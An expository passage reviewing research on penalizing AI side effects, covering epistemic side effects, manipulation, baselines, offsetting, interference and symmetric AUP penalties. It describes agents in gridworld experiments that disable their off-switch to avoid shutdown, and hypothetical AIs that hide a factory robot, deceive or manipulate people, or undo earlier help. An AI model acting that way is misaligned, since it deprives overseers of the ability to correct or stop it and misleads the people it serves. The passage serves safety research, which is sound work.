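*Epistemic Side Effects* (Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith, 2023) calls this kind of damage an *epistemic side effect*, meaning a change in what someone knows or believes that is not part of the AI's stated objective. One of the paper's examples is a changed password that locks you out of your account. An AI can also create false beliefs, for instance by secretly moving something from where a person expects to find it. True beliefs can do harm too, as in the paper's example of an assistant that correctly tells someone a shopping mall is open, and the person catches an infection there.

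To detect such effects, Klassen and colleagues made a person's value, V(h, s), depend on both the actual state s and the history h of what the person has observed and done. In the storeroom, h contains the old code and s contains the new one. The owner types a code based on h, but s determines whether it opens the door. The robot's reward includes the expected value of V(h, s) at the end of its task, averaged over the value functions the person might have.

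The researchers tested this in a simulated kitchen and first published the results in 2022. A robot cooks a meal and leaves, and then a simulated person comes in. The person can't see inside closed cupboards and didn't see what the robot did. The researchers compared three robots. One considered only its own task, another assumed that the person could see everything, and the third took the person's limited view into account. The table gives the added burden on the person, where each additional step counts as 1 point.

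| What the robot considers | A: needs dishes | B: needs utensils | C: needs dishes, checks one cupboard | D: wet floor | E: expired food |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own task only | 7 | 0 | task fails | 10 | 8 |
| A person who sees everything | 0 | 1 | 0 | 10 | 8 |
| A person with a limited view | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In A, B and C, the robot takes utensils from one cupboard and dishes from another. The robot that considered only its own task left everything in the corner cupboard because that was quickest. The robot that assumed the person could see everything put everything in the other cupboard, which was closer for the person. The third robot gave up 4 points to return each item to where the person expected it.

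In D, a sign warns of a wet floor. A robot that assumes the person can see the water has no reason to protect the sign, so it takes the short route and knocks the sign over. The person slips and loses 10 points. The third robot walks around the sign and loses 2 points.

C also tests what happens when the robot's model is wrong. The robot expected the person to check the second cupboard if the first was empty, but the person gave up after the first. Returning everything to its place still worked because it didn't depend on how the person would search.

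In E, a cupboard contains expired food. If the robot leaves the door open, the person sees the food, eats it without noticing that it has expired, and gets sick. The third robot closes the cupboard, which protects the person by keeping them from learning something true. The robot is penalized for deceiving people only if their results suffer, and it gets no credit for telling them the truth. Klassen and colleagues acknowledged that their method cannot penalize false beliefs directly.

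### Manipulation

An AI can also take away a person's ability to get what they want by influencing their choices, even if it removes no options and hides no facts. In Turner's example, a person asks an AI which shoes to buy. If they would end up with blue ones whatever they wanted at the start, he thinks the AI has probably manipulated them.

The human policy function can capture the effect of persuasion. Suppose a shop has red, blue and black shoes, and getting the preferred colour is worth 1. Without the AI, the person buys what they want, so their attainable utility is 1 whichever colour they prefer. If the AI talks every customer into buying blue, attainable utility stays at 1 if they prefer blue and drops to 0 if they prefer red or black. A model of perfect play would miss this loss because the red and black shoes are still on the shelf, so the model has to include how the person responds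 to persuasion.

The measure also has to judge the result by the person's original goal. Suppose an AI persuades someone who wanted red shoes to prefer blue ones, and they leave the shop delighted. The measure registers a loss only if pol(red) describes what a person who starts out wanting red would go on to do, and the program still scores the result by whether they got red shoes. The measure would then also count honest advice as a loss if it changed someone's mind for good reasons.

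Even a realistic model can give an AI a reason to deceive people. Heitzig and Potham warn that their AI might give people false beliefs about how others will behave if accurate beliefs would leave everyone less able to reach their goals. They suggest also penalizing the AI for the gap between how people expect each other to behave and how the AI expects them to behave.

### Working without a full model

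Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues in Toronto replaced the human policy function with simpler inputs. One is the probability distribution over value functions from the first kitchen experiment. It requires specifying how good each final situation would be for a person, but not how the person would pursue a goal. They usually averaged over these functions, but they also tried using only the lowest value. When they did this in their doll experiment, the first agent left the doll where the longest distance anyone had to go was as short as possible.

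Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith, in *Epistemic Side Effects & Avoiding Them (Sometimes)*, a 2022 workshop version of their paper, suggested that the robot could estimate the person's value functions by simulating the person. It would draw possible reward functions at random, learn a policy for each one based on what the person can observe, and estimate the resulting values. This assumes that the robot knows what the person can see and that the two have equivalent actions available. If the robot wrongly assumes that the person can do whatever it can, it will again put things on shelves that only it can reach.

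The other substitute needs even less information. In reinforcement learning, an *option* is a skill that an agent can start in certain situations, called its *initiation set*, and follow until it finishes. The robot's reward depends on how likely it is that the next person can start their skill from the situation the robot leaves behind. The robot doesn't need to know how the person would carry out the skill or how much they would gain from it.

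Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues used this version in the mail-room experiment. The skill is collecting a package, and each of the five later agents can start it only if the key is somewhere that agent is allowed to go. The auxiliary reward is α₂ times the fraction of the five agents that can start the skill.

| Weight α₂ | Where the first agent leaves the key | Others who can use it | Auxiliary reward |
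|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Room 1 | 40% | 0.4 |
| 5 | Room 2 | 80% | 4 |
| 25 | Common area | 100% | 25 |

Each step subtracts 1 point, so the weight limits how many extra steps are worthwhile. At a weight of 1, making the key available to everyone would add only 0.6 points, less than one step subtracts. At a weight of 5, choosing Room 2 over Room 1 adds 2 points, which offsets up to two extra steps. Including the fifth agent, which can use only the common area, adds 1 point at a weight of 5 and 5 points at a weight of 25, so the first agent makes the longer trip only at the higher weight.

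Using an initiation set obscures the difficulty in the storeroom example but doesn't solve it, because someone still has to decide whether the owner can start the skill "open the storeroom" after the code has changed. If the designer specifies that anyone standing at the lock can start it, the AI again receives no penalty for resetting the code.

### Imperfect choice in recent measures of power

Heitzig and Potham's two papers model people who make mistakes. In the 2025 version, a person acts out of habit with probability ν. Otherwise, they choose each action with a probability proportional to $e^{\beta Q}$, where Q is how good they think the action is for their goal. If β is 0, they choose at random, and if β is very large, they nearly always choose the action they think is best. The person also has fixed beliefs about what other people will do, and these may be wrong. Habits and beliefs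 can both reflect social norms, such as which side of the road to drive on.

This model can show when more options make a person less powerful. Suppose an AI offers a menu of k actions, each of which achieves a different goal, and the person never acts out of habit. Their chance of picking the right action is

$$\frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta}+k-1}$$

When β and ζ are both 2, a person with two options has 0.63 bits of power, and a person with six has 1.09. With twenty options, the person has only 0.65 bits, because they pick the right one just 28 per cent of the time. A person who never made mistakes would have 4.32 bits with twenty options. Heitzig and Potham show that the best number of options is about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), which is 6.4 here.

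The same reasoning can lead an AI to ask for confirmation. Suppose a person gives the wrong order or answer 10 per cent of the time, and each further step reduces the value of reaching their goal by 1 per cent. By the formula in the 2026 paper, their capability is 0.891 if the AI obeys at once, 0.964 if it asks for confirmation once, and 0.958 if it asks twice. The AI therefore asks once. In the 2025 paper, which did not count the delay in the final round of questions, the AI asked twice.

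Heitzig and Potham also tested their method in a gridworld where a locked door stood between a simulated person and their goal. The AI did not know the goal and treated every open cell as a possible goal. In all five training runs, it fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way. This shows that an AI can help someone without guessing what they want, at least in a small world where its model of the person is correct. Both papers leave tests with real people for later.

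### How much depends on the human policy function

Turner concedes that nobody can work out a human policy function for every goal. He introduced the function to analyse what people want from an AI they can correct, and used it to define non-obstruction, which means that switching the AI on leaves the person no worse off for any goal in a stated set. He argues that the function only has to make sense as a concept for that purpose.

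A commenter on an online forum objected that the definition depends heavily on the function pol. Another reader warned that if pol models people as very good at pursuing their goals, an AI can satisfy the definition while creating a situation that is disastrous for anyone less capable. The door code is a small example, since an owner who types the right number has no problem. Turner replied that he was offering a way to think about the problem, not a rule for an AI to follow.

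This reply works for a definition, but someone building a penalty has to put an actual function into the program. Heitzig and Potham face the same difficulty, because their 2026 paper takes a model of human behaviour as given. They warn that training could produce a convenient but inaccurate model, which could lead to "wishful thinking". Klassen and colleagues suggested in 2023 that a sufficiently advanced language model might be able to predict what people would believe in a given situation. This could help with the storeroom, where the question is only whether the owner knows the code. It would be harder to predict what the owner would do over several years in pursuit of each of a thousand goals.

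### Predicting the AI

In the Toronto experiments, the AI has finished before the person begins, so there is nothing to predict. When the two act alongside each other, the calculation becomes circular because the AI's policy depends on the penalty, the penalty depends on what the person can achieve, and that depends on the AI's policy.

Heitzig and Potham (2026) avoid the circularity by assuming a world that eventually ends and never returns to an earlier state. A program can then start from the final states, where nobody has anything left to do, and work backwards. In a world that can repeat itself, their equations may have several solutions. For example, a person who expects to act carelessly later has less to gain from being careful now, so both careful and careless behaviour can be consistent with the same model.

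The person also has to predict what the AI will do, and may be wrong. The 2025 paper therefore separates the person's prediction from the program's. The person in the model chooses their actions assuming that the AI will do whatever is worst for them, unless it has committed not to. The program uses the AI's actual policy to estimate how well the person will do.

Suppose a person wants the AI to do either A or B, makes no mistakes, and can press one of two buttons. If the AI has committed to what each button does, the person gets what they want and has 1 bit of power. If the AI just does A, they have 0 bits. If the AI will respond to the buttons but hasn't labelled them, the person has to guess, and with ζ at 2 their power is −1 bit. An AI designed to increase people's power will therefore label the buttons.

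Heitzig and Potham say they chose the worst-case assumption because it gives the AI an incentive to tell people what it will do, not because it is realistic. Most people don't expect the worst from every machine they use. A designer who wanted an accurate estimate of what people can achieve might have to weaken or give up this incentive.

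## The baseline against which a loss is measured

A loss of ability is the difference between an estimate of what the person could achieve in the baseline, s′, and an estimate of what they can achieve in the present situation, s. Depending on the baseline, an AI may be penalized for something it did, for something the person did, or for nothing.

Krakovna and colleagues described four baselines in 2018. The *starting state* is the situation when the AI began work. The *inaction* baseline is the situation that would exist now if the AI had done nothing since starting. The *stepwise inaction* baseline, which Turner and colleagues introduced for AUP, is the situation that would exist if the AI had acted as it did up to its latest step and then done nothing for that one step. The fourth, which Krakovna and colleagues credit to Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein, is the situation that would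 exist if nobody had ever switched the AI on.

In the gridworlds, an agent that does nothing has the same effect as one that is off, so the inaction and never-switched-on baselines are the same. With real people they can differ, because someone with an idle robot in the hall may wait for it to help instead of making the other arrangements they would make without a robot.

### Eating the cake

Suppose a person has a cake at noon and can eat it today or tomorrow. If no one interferes, they will eat it at three o'clock. An AI in the same house is doing an unrelated task, but it could hide the cake until tomorrow. The auxiliary goals are eating the cake today and eating it tomorrow, each worth 1 if achieved, with no discounting.

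| The person's attainable utility | Noon | Evening, AI left the cake alone | Evening, AI hid the cake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eat it today | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Eat it tomorrow | 1 | 0 | 1 |

By evening, the person has either had today's cake or missed it. Attainable utility counts only what they can still get, so the first goal is worth 0 either way.

Suppose loss is measured from the starting state. If the AI leaves the cake alone, the person eats their cake and has lost both options, an average loss of 1. If the AI hides the cake, the average loss is only 0.5. The AI therefore gets a smaller penalty for hiding the cake than for letting the person eat it.

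When the baseline is inaction, leaving the cake alone counts as no loss, because the person would also have eaten the cake if the AI had been idle. The AI therefore no longer has a reason to hide the cake.

A program that measures only at the end of the AI's task can miss the loss caused by hiding the cake. In the evening, the person can do more than if the AI had not hidden it, because they still have a cake for tomorrow. A penalty on losses alone would then be zero, even though the person wanted cake at three and could not find it. To detect that loss, the program has to measure between noon and three, when hiding the cake has cut the person's ability to eat it today from 1 to 0.

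### Interference and future tasks

Hiding the cake is a form of *interference*, which means blocking other people's actions or natural events to keep the measured penalty low. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) gave a formal test for it in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*. They choose a *baseline policy*, a default course of action such as doing nothing, and remove the reward for the task, so that the AI earns only the reward meant to prevent side effects. If any other policy then scores higher than the baseline, the AI has an incentive to interfere.

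Their method treats the AI's task as the first of two. Nobody knows what the second will be, so the AI earns an auxiliary reward for being able to do whatever comes next:

$$r_{\text{aux}}(s)=\beta\, D(s)\sum_i F(i)\,V_i(s)$$

Each future task i consists of reaching a particular state, and F(i) is its probability. V_i(s) is γ raised to the number of steps the AI would need to reach that state from s. The coefficient β sets how much future tasks matter, and D(s) is 1 once the current task has ended and 1 − γ before that.

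Used alone, this reward causes interference. Krakovna and colleagues prove it for a world with two states, which could be a cake on a plate and an empty plate. By default the first state turns into the second, and nothing can reverse the change, but the AI can prevent it. Keeping the cake on the plate leaves both states within reach. The AI therefore interferes whenever

$$F(\text{cake}) > (1-\gamma)\,F(\text{empty plate})$$

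With γ at 0.9, the agent has a reason to interfere unless the empty plate is at least ten times as likely as the cake to be the next goal.

To remove this incentive, the program imagines a second agent that has followed the baseline policy since the start and is now in state s′. The AI earns the reward for a future task only when both agents have reached the goal. In a world without randomness, the value of the task becomes

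$$V_i(s,s')=\min\big(V_i(s),\,V_i(s')\big)$$

The AI can't score higher on any task than the baseline would have allowed. If the cake would have been gone anyway, V_i(s′) is 0 for every task that needs it, and saving the cake earns nothing. The baseline policy earns the full V_i(s′) on every task, so no other policy can beat it. Krakovna and colleagues note that this gives the AI the same incentives as relative reachability, because the AI's shortfall from V_i(s′) is the loss that relative reachability counts.

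One test of the method used a gridworld version of a sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry person who eats it. The agent took the dish off the belt in every episode without the baseline policy and in none with it. When a neural network estimated the values instead of calculating them exactly, adding the policy reduced interference from 0.64 to 0.05 times per episode. The policy did not increase the number of side effects in the worlds that tested for broken vases and trapped boxes.

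The choice of baseline had the same effect in the 2018 experiments by Krakovna and colleagues. Agents with a penalty on relative reachability or attainable utility took the sushi when the baseline was the starting state, but left it alone under either inaction baseline.

All these agents measured their own abilities, and took the dish because they could still use it afterward. The argument also holds if a person's values replace the AI's in the minimum formula, provided the designer can estimate that person's values. But the proof covers only worlds without randomness, and people are hard to predict.

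Krakovna and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a person who walks into a room and knocks over a vase one time in ten. If an intact vase is worth 1 to its owner, a baseline that averages over both outcomes is worth 0.9. The AI incurs a penalty of 0.9 each time the person knocks the vase over, even if it did nothing, which gives it a reason to keep people out of the room. A fair comparison would depend on whether this visit was going to end in an accident. A simulator can replay the same visit with the AI idle, but the researchers saw no clear way to do so outside a simulation.

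### Undoing good work

An AI can also lower its penalty by *offsetting*, which means undoing a benefit to return to the baseline. *AI Safety Gridworlds* noted in 2017 that an agent measured against inaction might restore the default outcome once it had reached its goal.

Krakovna and colleagues built a small world to test whether an agent would undo its own rescue. A vase moves along a conveyor belt and will break at the end, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. The inaction baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had done nothing, where the vase breaks, so a penalty that counts any difference from that baseline continues for as long as the vase is intact. The agent can end the penalty by putting the vase back on the belt. Every penalty that counted gains as well as losses led to this behaviour with the inaction baseline, and none of them did with the stepwise baseline.

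The same calculation applies to a person's abilities. Suppose an AI earns a reward for repairing its owner's bicycle, and the repair raises the owner's average attainable utility by 0.2. The AI stays on for another 20 steps, and the penalty counts gains as well as losses.

Under the inaction baseline, the AI receives a penalty of 0.2 at each of the 20 steps, or 4 in total. It can avoid most of this by collecting its reward and then breaking the bicycle again. Under the stepwise baseline, it receives a penalty of 0.2 once, for the repair, and would receive another 0.2 for breaking the bicycle. A penalty on losses alone would give the AI little reason to break the bicycle under either baseline, because the repair takes almost nothing from the owner.

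### Delayed effects

The stepwise baseline resets at every step, which prevents offsetting but can also hide damage that takes time to appear. If an AI drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact one step later. From then on, the vase will break even if the AI does nothing, so the baseline includes the broken vase.

Turner and colleagues found this problem in AUP itself. In one of their gridworlds, an agent shuts down unless it disables its off-switch within two steps. Suppose the only auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for each step the agent stays on. Disabling the switch at once is worth 1/(1 − γ), or 250 at the γ of 0.996 used in the experiments. Waiting a step and then disabling it is worth 249. The penalty for disabling the switch at once is therefore 1, even though doing so keeps the agent on indefinitely. For this reason, the version of AUP that learned by trial and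 error disabled the switch.

A penalty on a person's ability can fail in the same way because it assumes that the person starts pursuing each goal immediately. Suppose an AI leaves a tap dripping above a storeroom, and the water will ruin the paint inside in an hour. Someone who wanted the paint now could fetch it in time, so their attainable utility hasn't changed. An hour later the paint is ruined whatever the AI does in that step, so the penalty misses the loss then too. The second robot that waited two turns before locking the garden gate exploited the same flaw.

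The usual remedy is an *inaction rollout*. The program predicts what will happen after the AI's action if the AI then does nothing, predicts what will happen if it also skips the action, and compares the two futures. Turner and colleagues compared them at a single later step. Krakovna and colleagues averaged over all later steps, with nearer ones counting for more:

$$RV_i(s)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k\,V_i(s_k)$$

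Here s_k is the situation k steps after s if the AI stays idle. In the storeroom, V for the goal of using the paint drops to 0 after an hour in only one of the two futures, so the dripping tap now incurs a penalty. For a person, s_k depends on what they do during those k steps, so the designer must forecast the person's ordinary behaviour as well as model how they would pursue each goal.

Even with rollouts, an AI may have no reason to prevent harm it has set in motion, as Krakovna and colleagues showed with the example of a door. An AI has to open the front door to go to the shop, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The vase breaks in the rollout, so the AI is penalized for opening the door, but the penalty is the same whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once the AI is outside, the vase would also break if the AI did nothing, so walking away adds no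 further penalty. If the baseline is instead inaction from the beginning, the vase stays intact in it because an idle AI would never have opened the door, and this gives the AI a reason to close the door.

Closing the door is also offsetting, since the AI undoes its own earlier action, but the owner would want it to. The stepwise baseline removes both good and bad offsetting. Krakovna and colleagues therefore recommended running the baseline from the beginning, although their 2018 paper had favoured the stepwise version for most penalties. To deal with bad offsetting, they suggested changing the task reward. If the AI earns a reward in every state where the vase is intact, not just when it rescues the vase, it forfeits the reward by breaking the vase. Similarly, a designer could reward the bicycle AI for each day the bicycle works.

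This proposal relies on the designer to specify which results of the task should last. That is easier than listing everything the AI should leave alone, but the designer can still get it wrong.

### Relying on the AI's help

Turner and colleagues chose the stepwise baseline partly because it accounts for how people respond to the AI. A comparison with a world where the AI never acted ignores the ways people rearrange their lives around it, though some of these changes leave them dependent on the AI.

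Suppose an AI drives its owner into town. When it started, the owner could cycle there, and their attainable utility for goals in town was 0.5. The AI raised this to 0.9, and the owner sold the bicycle. A bus route has since opened, but with only the bus, their attainable utility would be 0.2. If the AI had been idle all along, the owner would have both the bicycle and the bus, and their attainable utility would be 0.6. If nobody had switched the AI on, the owner would also have learned to drive, and their attainable utility would be 0.7. The AI is now considering whether to stop driving the owner permanently.

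| Baseline | Attainable utility in the baseline | Change if the AI stops driving | Change if it keeps driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 0.5 | −0.3 | +0.4 |
| Inaction throughout | 0.6 | −0.4 | +0.3 |
| Inaction at this step | 0.2 | 0 | +0.7 |
| Never switched on | 0.7 | −0.5 | +0.2 |

Under the stepwise baseline, the AI can stop driving without any penalty, because stopping is the same as doing nothing. If the penalty also counts gains, the AI incurs a penalty for every trip it makes. The other three baselines count stopping as a loss, but they measure the loss from what the owner could have done without the AI's help. None of them counts the full drop from 0.9 to 0.2 that the owner would experience.

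Krakovna and colleagues noticed a related problem with an AI that drives a car on a winding road. If the AI does nothing, the car crashes. Compared with a crash, spilling coffee on the seats doesn't make anything worse, so the AI has no reason to avoid it. They suggested a baseline in which the AI keeps following the road, but warned that such a baseline is hard to define without referring to a particular task.

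For the owner without a bicycle, the equivalent baseline would have the AI keep driving, so stopping would count as a loss of 0.7. But this baseline would turn every favour into a standing obligation. An AI that could foresee this might avoid helping, especially if it expected to be needed elsewhere later.

### If nobody had switched the AI on

Under Turner's definition of non-obstruction, a person must be no worse off with the AI on than if nobody had switched it on. He acknowledges two awkward cases.

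In the first case, switching on a friendly AI changes some trivial event, which starts a chain of events that ends with a nuclear bomb going off. By the definition, the AI has obstructed nearly every goal, although it did nothing that anyone would call obstructive. In the second case, people can achieve very little whether or not they switch the AI on, because another AI will soon appear and kill everyone. If the AI they switch on kills everyone first, it leaves them no worse off by the definition.

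Turner attributes both results to judging an AI by its effects instead of its intentions. The accidental disaster matters less for a penalty, because the program has to calculate the penalty in advance. Nobody can predict which trivial event will lead to a bomb, so the forecast includes about the same small risk whether the AI is on or off, and the two risks cancel.

The doomed world is a more serious problem because a program might well foresee it. The inaction baseline has the same weakness because it excludes goals that would have become unachievable anyway. That exclusion is also how it stops an AI from hiding a cake that the person is about to eat.

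Turner suggests measuring the loss over a limited period, such as a year. If the hostile AI were two years away, people could still achieve a great deal in the first year, so killing them now would count as an enormous loss. If it were two months away, limiting the period would help much less.

### The baselines in the published methods

The Toronto group's two methods for penalizing losses of other people's ability both use the starting state as the baseline. In the planning version, Klassen and colleagues count a goal as lost if another agent could achieve it before the AI acted and cannot afterwards. In the reinforcement-learning version, Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues offer a variant of the kitchen reward that compares the final situation with the initial one and ignores gains. Neither the kitchen experiment itself nor Heitzig and Potham's method uses a baseline, because both reward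 the AI for what others can achieve.

The Toronto methods avoid the cake problem because nobody else acts until the AI has finished. Klassen and colleagues acknowledge Amodei and colleagues' warning about measuring from the starting state, but reply that the weakness matters less in their setting because classical planning normally assumes that only the planner's actions change the world.

*Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) presents the method again and keeps the starting-state comparison. Its example is a robot chef in a student kitchen, and it treats the students' behaviour as part of the environment instead of modelling their actions explicitly. If the students could cook while the robot was working, every egg they used would count as a loss from the starting state, and the robot would have a reason to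 stop them from using the eggs.

Using the starting state as the baseline also permits a kind of offsetting. In a 2021 preprint, Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues noted that the AI's best policy might still be to harm people and then do just enough good to make up for it.

The same preprint includes a formula for agents that act at the same time. At each step, the AI earns its own reward plus a weighted share of the reward the others are probably receiving. In the preprint's example, an agent takes a tool from a shared shed and keeps it for its whole shift, long after it stops needing it. Others who need the tool have to wait, and under this formula the delay lowers the first agent's reward.

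This formula has no baseline. It handles the cake example well, because an AI that hides the cake loses its share of the person's enjoyment at three o'clock. But the formula counts what people receive rather than what they could achieve. If the AI destroyed a cake that the person was never going to eat, the formula would show no loss, whereas a penalty on attainable utility would. The other agents in the formula also follow fixed policies, so they cannot learn to rely on the AI while it works.

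## Penalties on both gains and losses

Once a designer has chosen a baseline, a person's ability can end up above it as well as below it. A *symmetric penalty* charges the AI for the size of the change in either direction. The human-measured version of the AUP penalty works this way. With the task reward and the scale included, the AI's reward is

$$R_{\text{sym}}(s,a)=R(s,a)-\lambda\cdot\frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|V^{H}_i(s_a)-V^{H}_i(s_\varnothing)\right|}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}V^{H}_i(s_\varnothing)}$$

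Task reward aside, the AI scores highest by leaving all of the person's abilities as they would have been anyway. Suppose one way of doing a task raises each ability by 0.3 and another lowers each by 0.3. Both receive the same penalty, and a third way that changes none of the abilities scores higher than either.

No one appears to have published an implementation of this penalty. The closest work is by Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues, whose formulas either reward gains in other people's ability or ignore them. All the experiments on symmetry therefore concern the AI's own abilities.

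### Why AUP counts gains

TurnTrout's 2018 essay first defined a bad impact as a loss of ability, then dropped the word "bad" to reach a symmetric definition that counts gains as well as losses. One of its examples of a large impact is a gain. An agent that narrowly improves an algorithm for the job at hand only slightly changes its ability to achieve most goals. If it develops a powerful algorithm that works for almost anything, it becomes better able to achieve almost every goal.

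A reader asked in the comments why accidentally helping a goal should be as bad as accidentally hurting it. Turner and colleagues conceded in *Conservative Agency* that the choice looks confusing at first, since nobody minds if an agent gets better at the correct goal. They penalized gains as well because people have to remain able to correct the agent. Suppose a factory robot predicts that people will shut it down if it does nothing. If it hides in the factory, it stays on, and its auxiliary Q-values are higher than they would be after a shutdown. A penalty on losses alone would then be zero, while a penalty on the absolute value of the change would be large.

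Taking the absolute value also penalizes a robot for switching itself off when it would stay on by default, because doing so reduces its abilities. Turner and colleagues wanted an agent that accepts shutdown without having a reason to bring it about. *Low impact agency* (2023), a review of methods of this kind, notes the further benefit that an agent keeping its abilities steady has a reason not to amass power or improve itself.

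### The ablation study

An ablation study changes one part of a design at a time to find out what each part contributes. Turner and colleagues ran one on their five gridworlds. The agent had to avoid pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a human, disabling the off-switch, putting a rescued vase back on its conveyor belt, and blocking a pallet on its way to a human. A tick in the table means that the agent got the best available outcome.

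| Agent | Crate | Human | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full AUP | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| AUP, losses only | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ |
| AUP, inaction baseline | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ |
| AUP, learning by trial and error | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Relative reachability | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ |
| No penalty | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ |

In the off-switch level, the agent shuts down before it can reach its goal unless it disables the switch. Disabling the switch counts as a side effect, so the best outcome is to leave the task unfinished. The researchers gave 1 point for reaching the goal and −2 for a side effect, and the agent did not observe the −2. Disabling the switch and finishing scored −1, and accepting shutdown scored 0.

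The variant that penalized only losses disabled the off-switch, for the same reason the factory robot would hide. It did as well as full AUP in the other four levels. Turner and colleagues expected that relative reachability would also pass all five levels if it used the absolute value and the stepwise baseline.

Krakovna and colleagues got a similar result on the same off-switch level. With the inaction baseline, agents penalized only for losses of reachability or attainable utility disabled the switch, and agents penalized for any difference left it alone. With the starting state as the baseline, agents left the switch alone under every penalty they tried, whereas Turner and colleagues' starting-state agent disabled it. The strength of the penalty may explain the disagreement. Turner and colleagues set λ to 0.67 and noted that their agent left the switch alone only when λ was above 1. Krakovna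 and colleagues tried strengths from 0.1 to 300 for each penalty and kept the best-performing one.

The result also depends on what shutdown does to the agent. *AI Safety Gridworlds* has its own interruption level, in which the agent gets stuck and the episode continues. Krakovna and colleagues report that the pattern did not hold there. *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects*, an essay on the same line of experiments, adds that the choice between penalizing all differences and penalizing only losses hardly mattered in the other test levels, apart from one case of offsetting.

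Symmetry may have worked only by luck, even in the level where it succeeded. A commenter on TurnTrout's essay pointed out that the off-switch in this gridworld could represent either a supervisor's signal, which the agent should respect, or an obstacle, which it should remove. The penalty is the same in both cases, and the agent can't determine from the level which one it faces.

### When the person gains the power

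The off-switch argument works because the agent that gains ability is also the one people may need to stop. It doesn't justify counting a person's gains, because disabling the switch already counts as a loss for the person if one of the auxiliary goals depends on the switch.

Penalizing gains can work against human control. Suppose the owner is five steps from the AI's wall switch, so their attainable utility for stopping it is 0.9⁵, or 0.59. The AI could raise this to 0.9 by giving them a remote control that works in one step. A symmetric penalty would count this as a change of 0.31, which gives the AI a reason not to hand over the remote. The AI has a similar reason not to explain what its buttons do.

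AUP penalizes an AI more for a general-purpose algorithm, the 2018 essay's example, than for a narrow improvement. The human equivalent of that algorithm might be learning to read, which helps with nearly every goal a person could have. The symmetric penalty is therefore larger for teaching someone to read than for teaching them one recipe, which helps with very few goals.

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues report that Du and colleagues (2020) gave an AI an auxiliary reward based on an estimate of a person's empowerment. In some cases this worked better than trying to infer the person's goal and help achieve it. A penalty on both gains and losses in the person's ability would instead discourage the AI from increasing that ability.

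### Arguments for counting a person's gains

One reason to keep the symmetric penalty is that the estimated gain may be wrong. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues warn that designers with a bad model of other people's values may believe that a policy improves wellbeing when it does not. Suppose an AI replaces an elderly man's old phone with a more capable one. It predicts that his average ability will rise by 0.2, but he can't work the new phone and his ability falls by 0.3. A penalty on losses only would be zero, because the AI predicted no loss. A symmetric penalty would penalize the predicted change of 0.2, which might be enough to make the AI leave the old phone alone.

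This protection works only when the error is large enough to look like a gain. If the model had predicted no change, as a model of perfect play does for the changed door code, both penalties would be zero. These errors are most dangerous when a designer rewards the AI for gains, because the AI then gets more reward by finding plans whose gains the model overestimates. An AI that gets no reward for gains has no reason to look for such plans. The argument from error is therefore a better argument against rewarding gains than for penalizing them.

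Unrequested help is a harder case. Suppose someone asks an AI to sort their email, and the AI finds a well-paid job offer in another city and accepts it for them. More money makes most of the person's goals easier, but they can no longer visit their parents on weekday evenings. If visiting their parents is one of the auxiliary goals, a penalty on losses alone will count the lost visits. If the designer left that goal out, only the symmetric penalty will reflect the drastic change, because it also counts the gains. The original AUP used random goals for much the same reason.

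That is an advantage, because no designer will list every goal that matters. But the penalty would be just as large if the person had asked the AI to accept the job. Another commenter on TurnTrout's essay raised this difficulty with the example of an owner who breaks a vase on purpose to make a kaleidoscope. The AI should then treat the broken vase as the new desired state. The penalty measures how much a change affects what someone can do, not whether they wanted it. A designer could exempt changes that the person has approved, which would deal with the job offer more directly. But the exemption would offer little protection if the AI could talk people into approving things.

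A person can also use new power against others. Suppose an AI gives its owner a master key to every flat in the building. The owner can now do more, so a penalty on losses is zero if the program measures only the owner. A symmetric penalty would discourage handing over the key. A penalty on losses would also discourage it if the program measured the neighbours too and predicted that the owner might use the key to enter their flats.

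The doll experiment by Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues included a test of this second approach. When the formula ignored gains, the agent left the doll where it was, because moving it closer to most of the others would have put the sixth agent at a disadvantage. The formula protected the sixth agent without penalizing benefits to the rest. Measuring the effects on everyone is much harder in a city than in a gridworld with six agents, though, and limiting how much power the AI gives its user might be a tolerable substitute where the people at risk are too numerous to model.

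### How the penalty discourages help

The argument against penalizing gains as well as losses is that an assistant's job is often to raise someone's abilities. Krakovna and colleagues note that penalizing all differences can impede desirable change more than penalizing only losses does. The commenter who raised the two readings of the off-switch also worried that the penalty could "cripple" an agent by making it settle for worse solutions than safety requires.

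Suppose an AI tutor earns a reward of 1 if a student passes an exam on Friday. It can drill the student on likely questions, which gives an 80 per cent chance of a pass and raises the student's average attainable utility by 0.05. It can also teach the subject properly, which gives a 90 per cent chance and raises average attainable utility by 0.4. With no penalty, the tutor teaches. With a symmetric penalty at a λ of 0.67, leaving out the scale, drilling scores 0.8 − 0.034 = 0.766 and teaching scores 0.9 − 0.268 = 0.632. The tutor therefore drills, which leaves the student more likely to fail and less well educated than teaching would.

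A designer who noticed this could lower λ. The tutor goes back to teaching once λ is below about 0.29, but the same λ also scales the penalty for losses. The tutor's penalty for, say, deleting the student's other coursework to make room for its own files would fall by more than half.

The same change gets a larger penalty when it affects someone who can do little to begin with, because the formula at the start of this section divides the change by the person's average attainable utility if the AI does nothing. Suppose an AI would earn a reward of 0.5 for building a ramp, and the ramp would raise its user's average attainable utility by 0.2.

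| Person's ability without the ramp | Change divided by scale | Penalty at λ = 0.67 | Reward for building the ramp |
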